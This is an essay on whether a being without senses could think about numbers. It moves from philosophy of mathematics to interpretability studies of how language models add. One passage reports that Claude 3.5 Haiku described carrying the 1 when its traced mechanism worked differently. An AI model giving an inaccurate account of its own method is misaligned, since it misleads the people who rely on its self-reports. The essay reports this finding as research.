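1. A pure thinker doing arithmetic is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible, unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt either that we have really conceived of it or that its possibility follows.
3. There is no defeater in this case.
4. So a pure thinker doing arithmetic is possible.

The second premise needs its exception because things can have hidden natures. Someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible because water is H₂O. Thinking might have a hidden nature too. Suppose psychologists discovered that every clear case of human thought involves some state T, and that only a being with senses can be in T. A machine without T would then only seem to think, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking is so closely tied to human beings, and he sees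 no good candidate for T. He adds that schminking would be on a par with thinking in many ways.

He considers five theories that might supply one. Each has a weak version, about some thoughts, and a strong version, about all thoughts. Only the strong version would rule out pure thinkers.

Barsalou and Prinz defend strong concept empiricism, the view that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. Chalmers finds this plausible for *red* but not for *two*, and thinks the psychological evidence on mathematics is against it. Even if the view were true of humans, it might not be true of every thinker, and Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might have concepts with no sensory basis.

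Strong externalism is the view that all thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers accepts that this is true of the concept *water*. He also accepts, following Burge, that it can be true even of *two* if the thinker relies on other people for the meaning of the word. But these examples don't show that someone who doesn't rely on others for meaning needs surroundings of a particular kind to think that two plus two is four.

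According to the first of the three remaining theories, the strong extended mind thesis, all thinking involves actively using things like notebooks. Chalmers, who devised the original notebook argument with Andy Clark, notes that it compares notebooks with memory inside the head, and so assumes that some thinking happens without tools. The other two, the strong embodied and enactive theses, make bodily processes or physical action part of all thought. Chalmers replies that arithmetic may require mental action but hardly seems to require moving anything.

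He is more cautious about geometry. He suspects that part of the ordinary concept of space comes from perceiving things as spread out around us, and a pure thinker would lack that part. It could still conceive of space mathematically. For example, it could think of a circle as all the pairs of numbers (*x*, *y*) for which *x*² + *y*² = 1, without any idea of what roundness looks or feels like. A pure thinker could also think "something causes my thoughts", but it could not fully grasp *red*, and it could probably think of Barack Obama only by description.

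Language models receive and produce text, so Chalmers compares them to a "pure thinker/talker", a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language, rather than to a pure thinker. He concludes only that a lack of other senses would not prevent a model from thinking, and does not claim that language models think. In a set of debate slides, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) answers "mu" to whether current models understand, meaning roughly that the question needs to be reformulated. He distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding, and suggests that the models of that time might do the first but not the second.

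### Does conceiving of a pure thinker show that one is possible?

People can seem to conceive of things that are impossible. Someone who hasn't worked out whether 7,917 is prime can apparently conceive of either answer, though only one is possible. Chalmers's second premise allows for this, since a calculation that finds factors of 7,917 is a defeater. But his argument then depends heavily on how thoroughly people have looked for defeaters. Chalmers calls his own replies "far from conclusive" and allows that thought may yet prove to have some deep hidden nature.

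An opponent could also argue from conceivability to the opposite conclusion. It seems conceivable that thinking necessarily requires senses. If this is possible, then on the standard logic of possibility and necessity it is true, because whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. Chalmers could answer that we can describe a pure thinker's reasoning step by step, whereas the opponent has only considered a general claim about all thinkers without describing a situation in which it holds. This gives Chalmers some advantage, but not a decisive one.

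It's also unclear what a person conceives of here. Someone who imagines a pure thinker proving Euclid's theorem will probably imagine inner speech, which is a kind of auditory imagery, and then stipulate that the being has no such imagery. That leaves a series of states that follow one another as the steps of a proof do. Calling these states thoughts about primes assumes that something makes them about primes, which the opponent may doubt. The case for pure thinkers would be much stronger with an account of what makes the states about primes.

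### Which objects are the numbers?

In *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), Benacerraf argued that there is no particular object for a thought about 3 to pick out. He imagined two children who learn set theory first and are then told which sets the numbers are. Both start with the empty set, ∅, but one learns John von Neumann's rule, which makes each number the set of all smaller numbers, while the other learns Ernst Zermelo's, which makes each next number the set whose only member is the number before it.

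| Number | Von Neumann | Zermelo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

The children agree about every sum and every prime, but they disagree about whether 1 is a member of 3. Nothing in arithmetic or its applications favors either answer, and 3 can't be both of the sets they identify it with. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets, or objects of any kind. On this view, known as structuralism, arithmetic describes a structure with a first position, a next position after each one, and no end. Anything arranged that way can serve as the numbers.

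Benacerraf's argument makes it easier to explain how a pure thinker could think about numbers. If thinking about 3 meant picking out one object from many candidates, it would be hard to see how a being with no contact with anything could do it. But if it only means thinking about a position in a structure, the thinker's own reasoning might be enough. Chalmers expects pure thinkers to be "largely structuralist thinkers", whose concepts get their content from the roles they play in thought. The question is then whether a finite thinker's reasoning can determine which operations and which structure it is thinking about.

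### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a doubt about the operations in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Everyone who can add has only ever done finitely many sums, so there are numbers larger than any they have added. Suppose that for one person every number so far has been below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A skeptic suggests that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant *quus*, which works as follows:

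- If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

The skeptic's suggestion is absurd, but it fits every sum the person has done. Kripke asks what fact about the person makes it false. Citing the rule for adding columns of digits and carrying doesn't answer him, because the person has applied that rule only finitely many times too, and the skeptic can reinterpret its words in the same way.

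Appealing to visible objects does not answer Kripke's skeptic. The person might say that adding 68 and 57 means combining heaps of 68 and 57 marbles and counting the result. The skeptic replies that by "count" the person meant *quount*, which is like counting except that the answer is 5 when the heap was made from two smaller ones and at least one of those had 57 or more marbles. The skeptic's problem is therefore no worse for a thinker without senses than for someone who can see.

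A more promising reply is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that nobody is disposed to give any answer when the numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. He makes the same point about machines, which have limited memory and sometimes break. Appealing to what the designer meant the machine to do raises the same question about what the designer meant.

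David Lewis held that when two interpretations fit a person's use of a word equally well, the one that assigns it the more natural meaning is correct. Addition is more natural than quaddition, so people mean addition. Not everyone accepts that some operations are more natural than others independently of our interests. But if Lewis's reply works for people, it also works for a pure thinker, because it doesn't involve the senses.

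### Numbers larger than all the ordinary ones

Quus and plus give different answers to some sums. Logicians have found another difficulty, which remains even for a thinker who gets every sum right.

Mathematicians often reason about whole numbers from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. These describe zero, the next number after each number, addition and multiplication, and include a principle of induction for every property that one can express in this vocabulary. A *model* of the axioms is any collection of objects, with operations on them, that makes the axioms true. In the standard model, one can reach every member from zero in a finite number of steps. But there are also nonstandard models, and the usual way to show this is short:

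1. Add a new name, *c*, to the language, along with infinitely many statements: *c* is greater than 0, *c* is greater than 1, *c* is greater than 2, and so on.
2. Any finite selection of these statements is compatible with the axioms. If the selection goes up to "*c* is greater than 1,000", for example, *c* could be 1,001.
3. According to the compactness theorem of logic, if every finite selection from a list of statements has a model, then the whole list has one.
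4. So the axioms have a model with a member, *c*, that is greater than every ordinary number.

Someone counting down from *c* would pass *c* − 1 and *c* − 2 but never reach an ordinary number. Euclid's theorem is still true in such a model, so the model contains primes larger than every ordinary number. A pure thinker that proves the theorem from the axioms has not ruled out these extra primes. Learning more arithmetic would not help, because the same construction works if we replace the axioms with every truth that their vocabulary can express.

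Human mathematicians use the same axioms. They can also see and touch collections of things, but only finite ones. Every nonstandard model contains all the ordinary finite numbers, so perception can't show a mathematician that there are no numbers beyond these.

A common response is to strengthen induction so that it applies to every *collection* of numbers, whether or not anyone can describe the collection. This stronger principle excludes nonstandard models, but it requires second-order logic, which generalizes over collections as well as individual things. Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, object that the idea of all collections of numbers is much more problematic than the idea of a number. Tim Button and Sean Walsh have defended a more recent view based on results in second-order logic. Picollo and Waxman, in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*,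 think this view arguably explains how people pick out a unique structure, but that a theory of mathematical content has to explain more than that.

### Does the ability to add settle which numbers we mean?

Halbach and Horsten propose a different solution, which relies on what people can do rather than on further axioms. It uses Stanley Tennenbaum's 1959 theorem that no countable nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic has computable addition or multiplication. A model is countable if we can label its members with the ordinary numbers. Its addition is computable if some program can take the labels of any two members and print the label of their sum. *Tennenbaum's Theorem for Models of Arithmetic*, by Kaye, uses the term "recursive" for computable models.

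The proof for addition goes roughly as follows:

1. Call a program a zero-printer if it prints 0 when it receives its own text as input, and a one-printer if it prints 1. No program can sort them by printing 1 for every zero-printer, 0 for every one-printer, and either 0 or 1 for all other programs. If such a program received its own text and printed 1, it would be a one-printer, and so should have printed 0. If it printed 0, it would be a zero-printer, and so should have printed 1.
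2. Now list all programs and assign a prime to each one: 2 to the first, 3 to the second, 5 to the third and so on. Run the first *k* programs on their own texts for *k* steps, and multiply together the primes of those that print 0. The product is divisible by the primes of these zero-printers and not by the prime of any one-printer.
3. The Peano axioms imply that there is such a product for every *k*. In a nonstandard model, *k* can be greater than every ordinary number. The product, *d*, is then divisible by the prime of every zero-printer, however long it takes to print, and still not by the prime of any one-printer.
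4. Suppose that addition in this model were computable. To find out whether a prime *p* divides *d*, a program could search for a member of the model that gives *d* when we add up *p* copies of it and a remainder less than *p*. It could then sort zero-printers from one-printers by checking whether the remainder was 0. Since no program can do this, addition in the model is not computable.

Halbach and Horsten combine the theorem with the claim that numbers are for calculating, so anything that nobody could calculate with, even in principle, would not be a number. They conclude that anyone who accepts the Peano axioms and can add must be talking about the standard model. Being able to compare numbers would not be enough, because in some nonstandard models a program can tell which of two members is greater.

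They recognize that this may be circular, since textbooks define "computable" in terms of the whole numbers. They reply that people also have an everyday notion of following a procedure, which applies to things like identifying a mushroom and doesn't presuppose arithmetic. They need the Church-Turing thesis to connect this everyday notion with the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a common formulation is that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, can carry out every effective computation.

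A further difficulty is that people follow procedures on symbols, so the argument works only if every number has a symbol. If people could already tell that every number has an ordinary numeral, they could exclude nonstandard models without any theorem. Halbach and Horsten conclude that the numbers must themselves be symbols. On their final proposal, arithmetic is about systems of notation on which people can compute and which satisfy the Peano axioms. No single system is special, so the Romans calculated with the same numbers as we do. If Halbach and Horsten are right, even human arithmetic is fundamentally about numerals, so it's no criticism of a pure thinker to say that its arithmetic is too.

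Button and Smith (2012) argue in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* that the theorem doesn't help. They imagine a skeptic, Thoralf, who has no objection to abstract objects but doubts that anything we do picks out the standard model. Addition is computable if a computer could find any sum in a finite number of steps, but Thoralf will ask what "finite" means. If it could cover nonstandard numbers, a calculation with a nonstandard number *c* of steps would also count as finite.

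Button and Smith compare the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem with a much simpler one. People can count down from any number to zero, and only in the standard model is every number finitely many steps from zero, so people must be talking about the standard model. The simpler argument obviously assumes what Thoralf questions, and they think the argument from the theorem does too. The everyday notion of a procedure doesn't help, because in practice people can add only fairly short numerals. Saying that they could add longer ones "in principle" means that they could do it given any finite amount of time.

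Button and Smith think Thoralf's original position is confused, and they don't conclude that nobody means the standard numbers. They object that Thoralf uses mathematics to describe the nonstandard models while treating all mathematics as a language that still needs an interpretation. A more careful skeptic could avoid this confusion, but would be left with the general question of how people can refer to abstract objects, which isn't specific to Tennenbaum's theorem.

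In *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, Horsten defends a revised version of the proposal by separating the task of explaining how people's words come to refer to the standard numbers from the task of convincing someone who doubts that they do. A philosopher of science can likewise ask how the word "molecule" came to refer to molecules without first proving that molecules exist. On Horsten's account, a child's arithmetic is about the standard numbers because she accepts the principles of arithmetic and has mastered a procedure for adding. She doesn't need a concept of finiteness, because it's enough that her calculations do in fact end.

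Horsten also reports Øystein Linnebo's objection that if we can appeal to what people are able to do, counting seems sufficient and Tennenbaum's theorem unnecessary. Horsten answers that the child can't learn from counting that there are no numbers other than those she can reach by counting. Her teacher could tell her this, but she would already need the concept of a standard number to understand it fully. By contrast, a child who has mastered addition has a procedure for adding *any* two numbers.

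Button and Smith seem right that the theorem would not persuade a skeptic, but an account of reference doesn't have to do that, as Horsten seems right to say. His preference for adding over counting is less convincing. The child learns from her teacher that her procedure works for any two numbers, and "any two numbers" seems no easier to understand than "every number can be reached by counting". She also does only finitely many sums, so Kripke's skeptic can still ask why her procedure is one for addition. Horsten says he has nothing to add to the discussion of that problem.

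None of the abilities in Horsten's account requires senses. The thinker has to accept certain principles and follow a procedure on symbols that have parts, and the symbols could be in the thinker's mind. If these abilities are enough for a child to think about the standard numbers, a thinker without senses could think about them too. Whether any language model has these abilities is an empirical question.

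### Computing with numbers or with notation

People add by working with digits, and computers by changing electrical states that stand for digits. Stewart Shapiro, a philosopher at Ohio State University, argued in 1982 that computation, strictly speaking, therefore applies only to strings of symbols. Rescorla (2007), in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, disagrees, though he begins with an observation that seems to support Shapiro. A machine that doubles a row of strokes computes different functions depending on what the rows stand for:

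| What the rows stand for | Input: 4 strokes | Output: 8 strokes | Function of *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* strokes stand for *n* | 4 | 8 | 2*n* |
| *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n* | 3 | 7 | 2*n* + 1 |
| *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n* in the input, *n* strokes in the output | 3 | 8 | 2*n* + 2 |

These conventions are all harmless, but others are not. Suppose that the even numerals denoted the primes in order, so that "0" denoted 2, "2" denoted 3 and "4" denoted 5, while the odd numerals denoted all the other numbers. Anyone could then tell whether a number was prime by looking at the last digit of its numeral. Programs can already test for primes. But logicians can also assign a number to each sentence of arithmetic, and no program can pick out the numbers of all the true ones. If the even numerals denoted exactly those numbers, anyone could pick them out by looking at the last digit.

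Some notations must therefore be unacceptable. Shapiro accepts a notation if there is a procedure that turns the numeral for any number into the numeral for the next. Rescorla requires a procedure for determining which number each numeral denotes. The two tests give the same results as long as every number has exactly one numeral. Rescorla thinks his test explains why notations matter, because people who can't work out what their symbols stand for are only rearranging marks.

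*Computing with numbers and other non-syntactic things* (Shapiro 2017), a summary of a later talk, attributes to Rescorla the view that it makes sense to compute "directly" with numbers. Rescorla's position in 2007 was less extreme. He allowed that some notation, on paper or in the mind, may well come between people and numbers, but held that "Mediated computation is still computation." He compared Shapiro's reasoning to an old philosophical argument that people perceive only their own ideas, since they perceive everything else by means of ideas. *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers* (Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels 2022) notes that Rescorla later conceded that Turing computation on anything other than symbols presupposes a notation. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to describe the result as computing with numbers.

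Rescorla's comparison seems right. If using numerals prevented a thought from being about numbers, nobody would ever have thought about 7,919. So even if a language model only handles tokens, it might still think about numbers. But Rescorla also requires that whoever does the computing be able, in principle, to work out which number each symbol denotes, and it isn't obvious what this ability consists in.

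Shapiro and colleagues use Kripke's notion of a "buck-stopper", a term that leaves a person with no sensible question about which number it denotes. For most educated adults, "24" is a buck-stopper but a row of 24 strokes is not. Decimal numerals stop being buck-stoppers when they get too long, as Burge observed of a numeral with 37 digits. Some numbers have no buck-stopper for us, such as the product of two 60-digit primes, which one computer might send to another to secure a payment.

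Theories of computation consider an ideal agent with unlimited time and memory. Shapiro and colleagues argue that, for this agent, a row of strokes always settles which number it denotes, because it displays that number directly. People usually see or feel the strokes, but a pure thinker could have a row of inner symbols. An opponent might object that it would have to inspect those symbols, which is a kind of perception. But Chalmers doesn't count introspection as a sense, and counting it would weaken the perception requirement, as it did for Barsalou.

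### Deferring to mathematicians

A pure thinker has to give its words or inner symbols meaning by itself. A language model learned "prime" from text written by mathematicians, teachers and students, and may be able to rely on what they mean by it.

Burge made this kind of reliance famous in 1979 with the example of a man who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The man is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. But his mistake is about arthritis only if he means by the word what doctors mean. Horsten observes that lay people similarly defer to mathematicians about numbers. Chalmers extends the idea to his thinker/talker, which could come to think about Barack Obama by reading sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", just as newspaper readers do. The name connects the reader to Obama because people who met him, or heard of him from others, passed it on.

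No causal chain leads back to the number 17, since numbers cause nothing, but one can lead back to people who use "17" and "prime" in a particular way. Suppose a model consistently treats 91 as prime, although 91 = 7 × 13. If we consider only the model's own use of the word, we might interpret "prime" as standing for some other property that 91 does have. But if the model defers to mathematicians, it means by "prime" what they mean, and it is wrong about 91.

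Deference takes more than repeating a word, since a parrot can say "prime" without deferring to anyone. Burge's patient already knows a good deal about arthritis, and he accepts the doctor's correction because he wants to use the word correctly. A model that withdrew its claim that 91 is prime when shown the factors would be doing something similar, but only if it also resisted bad corrections. If it gave up the claim that 97 is prime just as readily when a user objected, its behavior would show compliance rather than deference to the word's meaning.

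Deference also can't fully explain mathematical meaning, because either someone has to mean prime by "prime" without relying on anyone else, or the community has to establish the meaning together. Horsten admits that the mathematical community is no better placed than a five-year-old to prove to Kripke's skeptic that it can add arbitrary numbers.

Suppose a perception-first theory of human mathematics is correct, and mathematicians' thoughts about primes depend on having seen and touched groups of things. A model that defers to mathematicians would then depend on perception indirectly, as a person blind from birth relies on sighted people when using the word "red". Chalmers thinks that such a person's understanding of "red" is incomplete, because they don't know what red looks like. It's harder to say what a model's understanding of "prime" would lack without perception, since neither the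 definition of a prime nor Euclid's proof depends on how anything looks.

If a thinker can get content from perception indirectly, by relying on other people's senses, then a model's lack of senses is no reason to deny that it has thoughts about primes or dolphins. A theorist who instead requires each thinker to have its own senses has to explain why readers can acquire so many concepts from books.

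Readers can probably understand words for things they have never seen because they borrow the meanings of only a few words at a time from other people. Someone who has never seen a dolphin has seen water and other animals, and can understand a description in those terms. A text-only model would have to borrow the meanings of all its words at once, with none that it understood independently. This is a serious objection to the claim that it understands "dolphin". The objection is less serious for "prime" if the model can add, divide and follow proofs itself. Its grasp of arithmetic would then depend partly on these abilities, which are the ones a pure thinker would need, and partly on the people who taught it the words.

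People with senses wrote the text a language model learns from, so the model could think about primes even if all mathematical thought depends on perception. Its thinking about primes would therefore not prove that mathematical thought doesn't require perception.

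## What do language models compute when they do arithmetic?

Horsten's account of how a thinker comes to mean the ordinary whole numbers relies on the thinker having mastered a procedure for adding. A model's answers alone can't show whether it has such a procedure, because a memorized answer looks the same as a calculated one. But researchers can record a model's internal activity while it produces an answer, change part of that activity and run the model again. So far they have done this mostly with short sums and models that are now at least two years old. They have found something that is neither a table of memorized answers nor the method children learn at school.

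### Addition by rotation

The clearest result comes from a network that only did addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, 0 comes after 112, so 55 + 71 = 13. The researchers used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorized the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

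A clock with ten hours, from 0 to 9, shows what the network had learned. Each hour takes up 36 degrees, and adding two numbers means adding their angles:

- 7 is at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees.
- 5 is at 5 × 36 = 180 degrees.
- Together they make 432 degrees, which is 72 degrees past a full turn.
- 72 degrees is the position of 2.

So 7 + 5 = 2 on this clock, which matches the last digit of 12.

The network represents each position by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

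- cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*
- sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 7 and 5, the cosine of the sum is (−0.309)(−1) − (−0.951)(0) = 0.309. This is the cosine of both 72 degrees, the position of 2, and 288 degrees, the position of 8, so the network also needs the sine. The sine of the sum is 0.951, which of the two matches only 2.

The network then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct. On a clock with 113 hours, neighboring hours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's score of 1. The network avoids this problem by using five clocks at once. Adding 1 moves the hand by 14 hours on one clock and 35, 41, 42 and 52 hours on the others. If all five clocks counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one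 would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing the five frequencies that correspond to these clocks, after which the network did no better than chance. When they instead removed all the other frequencies, it did slightly better than the intact network. They also found that the rotation mechanism had formed well before the network's accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The jump came when the training penalty on large weights eliminated the memorized answers.

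Later work treats this result as established for modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it learns to use. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task.

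*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in Nanda's network as a transition from rote memorization to "principled understanding". The network clearly stopped relying on memorized answers, but it is less clear whether it understood anything about particular numbers. Its input represented each number as an arbitrary code with no digits. If we relabel the codes by doubling every number modulo 113, the sum 55 + 71 = 13 becomes 110 + 29 = 26, which is also true, and every other sum in the table stays true as well. A network that only adds therefore cannot distinguish the code for 1 from the code for 2, and only the researchers' labels determine which is which. A network that also learned multiplication could distinguish them, because multiplying by 1 leaves every number unchanged and multiplying by 2 does not. A language model has far more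 information for telling them apart, since "1" and "2" appear in its training text in counting, prices and proofs.

### Number helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar mechanism in three language models trained on general text. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98 percent.

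When GPT-J processes a number, its internal state is a list of 4,096 values. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the states for numbers fit a shape called a generalized helix. It combines a straight line, along which larger numbers lie farther out, with circles on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 27 is at 252 degrees on the circle for 10 and 97.2 degrees on the circle for 100, while 35 is at 180 and 126 degrees. Adding the angles on each circle gives 72 degrees (after subtracting a full turn) and 223.2 degrees, the positions of 62.

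Finding a pattern like this doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers often look for information inside a model by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the information from the model's activity. But a successful probe may show only that the activity carries the information, as a fossil can carry information about the size of a bone without representing it. A probe can even do the calculation itself. If one direction in a state tracks *a* and another tracks *b*, a probe that reads along the diagonal between them will output *a* + *b*, even if the model never adds the two. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that two earlier groups had modeled number states as a line and as a circle, but with limited evidence that these patterns affected what the models did.

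They therefore used a method called activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on one sum, such as 27 + 35, and save its state at the first number.
2. Run it on another sum, such as 61 + 35.
3. During the second run, replace the state for 61 with the saved state for 27, and measure how much the model's score for 62 goes up.

They then replaced the saved state with an artificial one, which they calculated from the helix alone. If the helix left out something the model needed, the artificial state would work less well. They compared it with two other artificial states, one made from the nine directions in which the real states varied most and one made from powers of the number (*a*, *a*² and so on). The table gives the largest rise in the correct answer's score on four tasks:

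| Task | Real state | Helix | Nine main directions | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86 percent of the effect of the real state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from the model's state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state. But for multiplication and the equation, the nine main directions did better than the helix, which suggests that the model also stores numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

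In GPT-J, components in layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use the cosine identity, but they could not isolate that step.

The straight part of the helix resembles the approximate number system because it represents a number's size with some noise. Preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would add much less accurately if it relied on this part alone. The circles make up for this by sharply separating neighboring numbers, which people cannot do when they estimate quantities.

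But the circles also reflect how people write numbers. In any notation, 27 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 10 and a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. The remainder for 10 is more useful only because people write numbers in decimal. The states in GPT-J also change abruptly at 100, which is a turning point only because numerals get a third digit there.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules rather than by following a general algorithm. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of its arithmetic, and 91 percent of these followed a pattern that a person could describe. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the score of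 answers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even, or when the answer has a particular remainder when divided by a given number.

Together, such rules can pick out one answer. For 226 − 68, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 and a rule for answers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and further rules could eliminate 168 and 178. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work in parallel, in no particular order.

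They too tested their account by switching off neurons. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and had less effect on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still favored the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply. When the model made mistakes, it still had many rules that applied, but together they supported the right answer slightly less than usual.

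The findings about helices and heuristics conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron for "answers ending in 8" responds to one position on the circle for 10, so a neuron that responds to the helix can look like a narrow rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular patterns are part of the mechanism. Researchers still dispute whether the parts amount to an algorithm.

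This matters for Horsten's account, which requires a procedure for adding *any* two numbers. School addition is such a procedure because it repeats the same step for each column of digits, however many there are. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't cover all numbers. Neither study reports a step that repeats in this way, but both used numbers that reach the model as single tokens, so it had no separate digits to work through. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. A model can also write out a long addition column by column, using each written step as input for the next. That would be a procedure in Horsten's sense, even if the model uses a set of narrow rules to produce each step.

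### Tracing 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They replaced part of the model with an approximate copy made of 30 million "features", components that are each active for a limited range of inputs and are easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced which features influenced which others.

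"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at the same time. On one path, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits, as many people have, but it combines this with a rough estimate instead of carrying a 1.

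When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to develop its own methods for doing it. The mismatch is good evidence that a model's description of its method is unreliable, but weaker evidence about whether the model represents numbers, since people can recognize a face without being able to describe how they do it.

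The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts without an explicit addition problem. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the end of a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the volume's year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

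In another example, the model used a number without writing it. Given the expression (4 + 5) * 3, it correctly produced 27. The features for 4 + 5 made the answer "9" more likely, but in the context of the multiplication they also activated features that used 9 as an intermediate step. If this analysis is right, the state for 9 is more than a tendency to produce the numeral "9".

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The intervention on the journal citation is stronger evidence than the tracing alone because it changed the output of the original model, not just that of the copy.

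### Would "5", "five" and "2 + 3" produce the same state?

A model could do all of this and still represent only numerals. One way to test this is to vary the notation. If a model represents the number 5, then "5", "five", "2 + 3" and "101" in binary should lead to a common internal state, or at least states that the model can use interchangeably. This stability is the nearest counterpart in mathematics to perceptual constancy.

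Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, sets a similar requirement. On Ni's definition, a model has a grounded representation of a number only if the representation is the same for different ways of writing it, such as 0.5, 1/2 and 50%. Ni bases the definition on Stevan Harnad's problem of how symbols can get meaning from anything but more symbols, and on Stanislas Dehaene's work on the human number sense, rather than on Burge's idea of constancy. But the comparison with constancy goes further than one might expect, because numerals have their own version of the underdetermination problem:

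| Notation | Number that "101" stands for |
|---|---|
| Binary (base 2) | 5 |
| Base 3 | 10 |
| Decimal (base 10) | 101 |
| Hexadecimal (base 16) | 257 |

An object that spans a given angle at the eye could be small and near or large and far away. Similarly, "101" could mean one hundred and one in decimal or five in binary. Telling which is right requires other cues, such as distance for the object or the word "binary" earlier in the sentence for the number. If those cues are misleading or missed, a person can see the angle or the digits correctly and still misjudge the size or the number. For example, someone who misses the word "binary" might read "101" as one hundred and one instead of five.

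Ni reports a well-known mistake in which language models claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and attributes it to the way they split numerals into tokens. The mistake may also arise because 9.11 comes after 9.9 in the numbering of software versions and book sections.

The evidence on whether models have this stability is incomplete. In the *Polymer* example, one feature works for sums in very different settings, but all the numbers are written in ordinary digits. The (4 + 5) * 3 example is more relevant, because the model reaches a 9 that appears nowhere in the expression. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for "the opposite of small" in English, French and Chinese. This shows stability across languages for words, but not whether it extends to numbers. Ni describes models' internal representations of magnitude as noisy and sensitive to format.

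Activation patching would be a more direct test. A researcher could save a model's state at "five" in one sentence and substitute it for the state at "7" in "7 + 3". If the answer changed from 10 to 8, the state for "five" could replace the state for "5", at least in addition. The researcher could then repeat the test with states saved from "2 + 3" and from "101" in a sentence about binary.

Even a model that treated all notations for a number alike would fall short of constancy in Burge's sense. Numbers don't cause the signs for them, and only convention connects "5" with "five". The model might have learned which signs are synonyms, or it might convert every other notation for five into the numeral "5".

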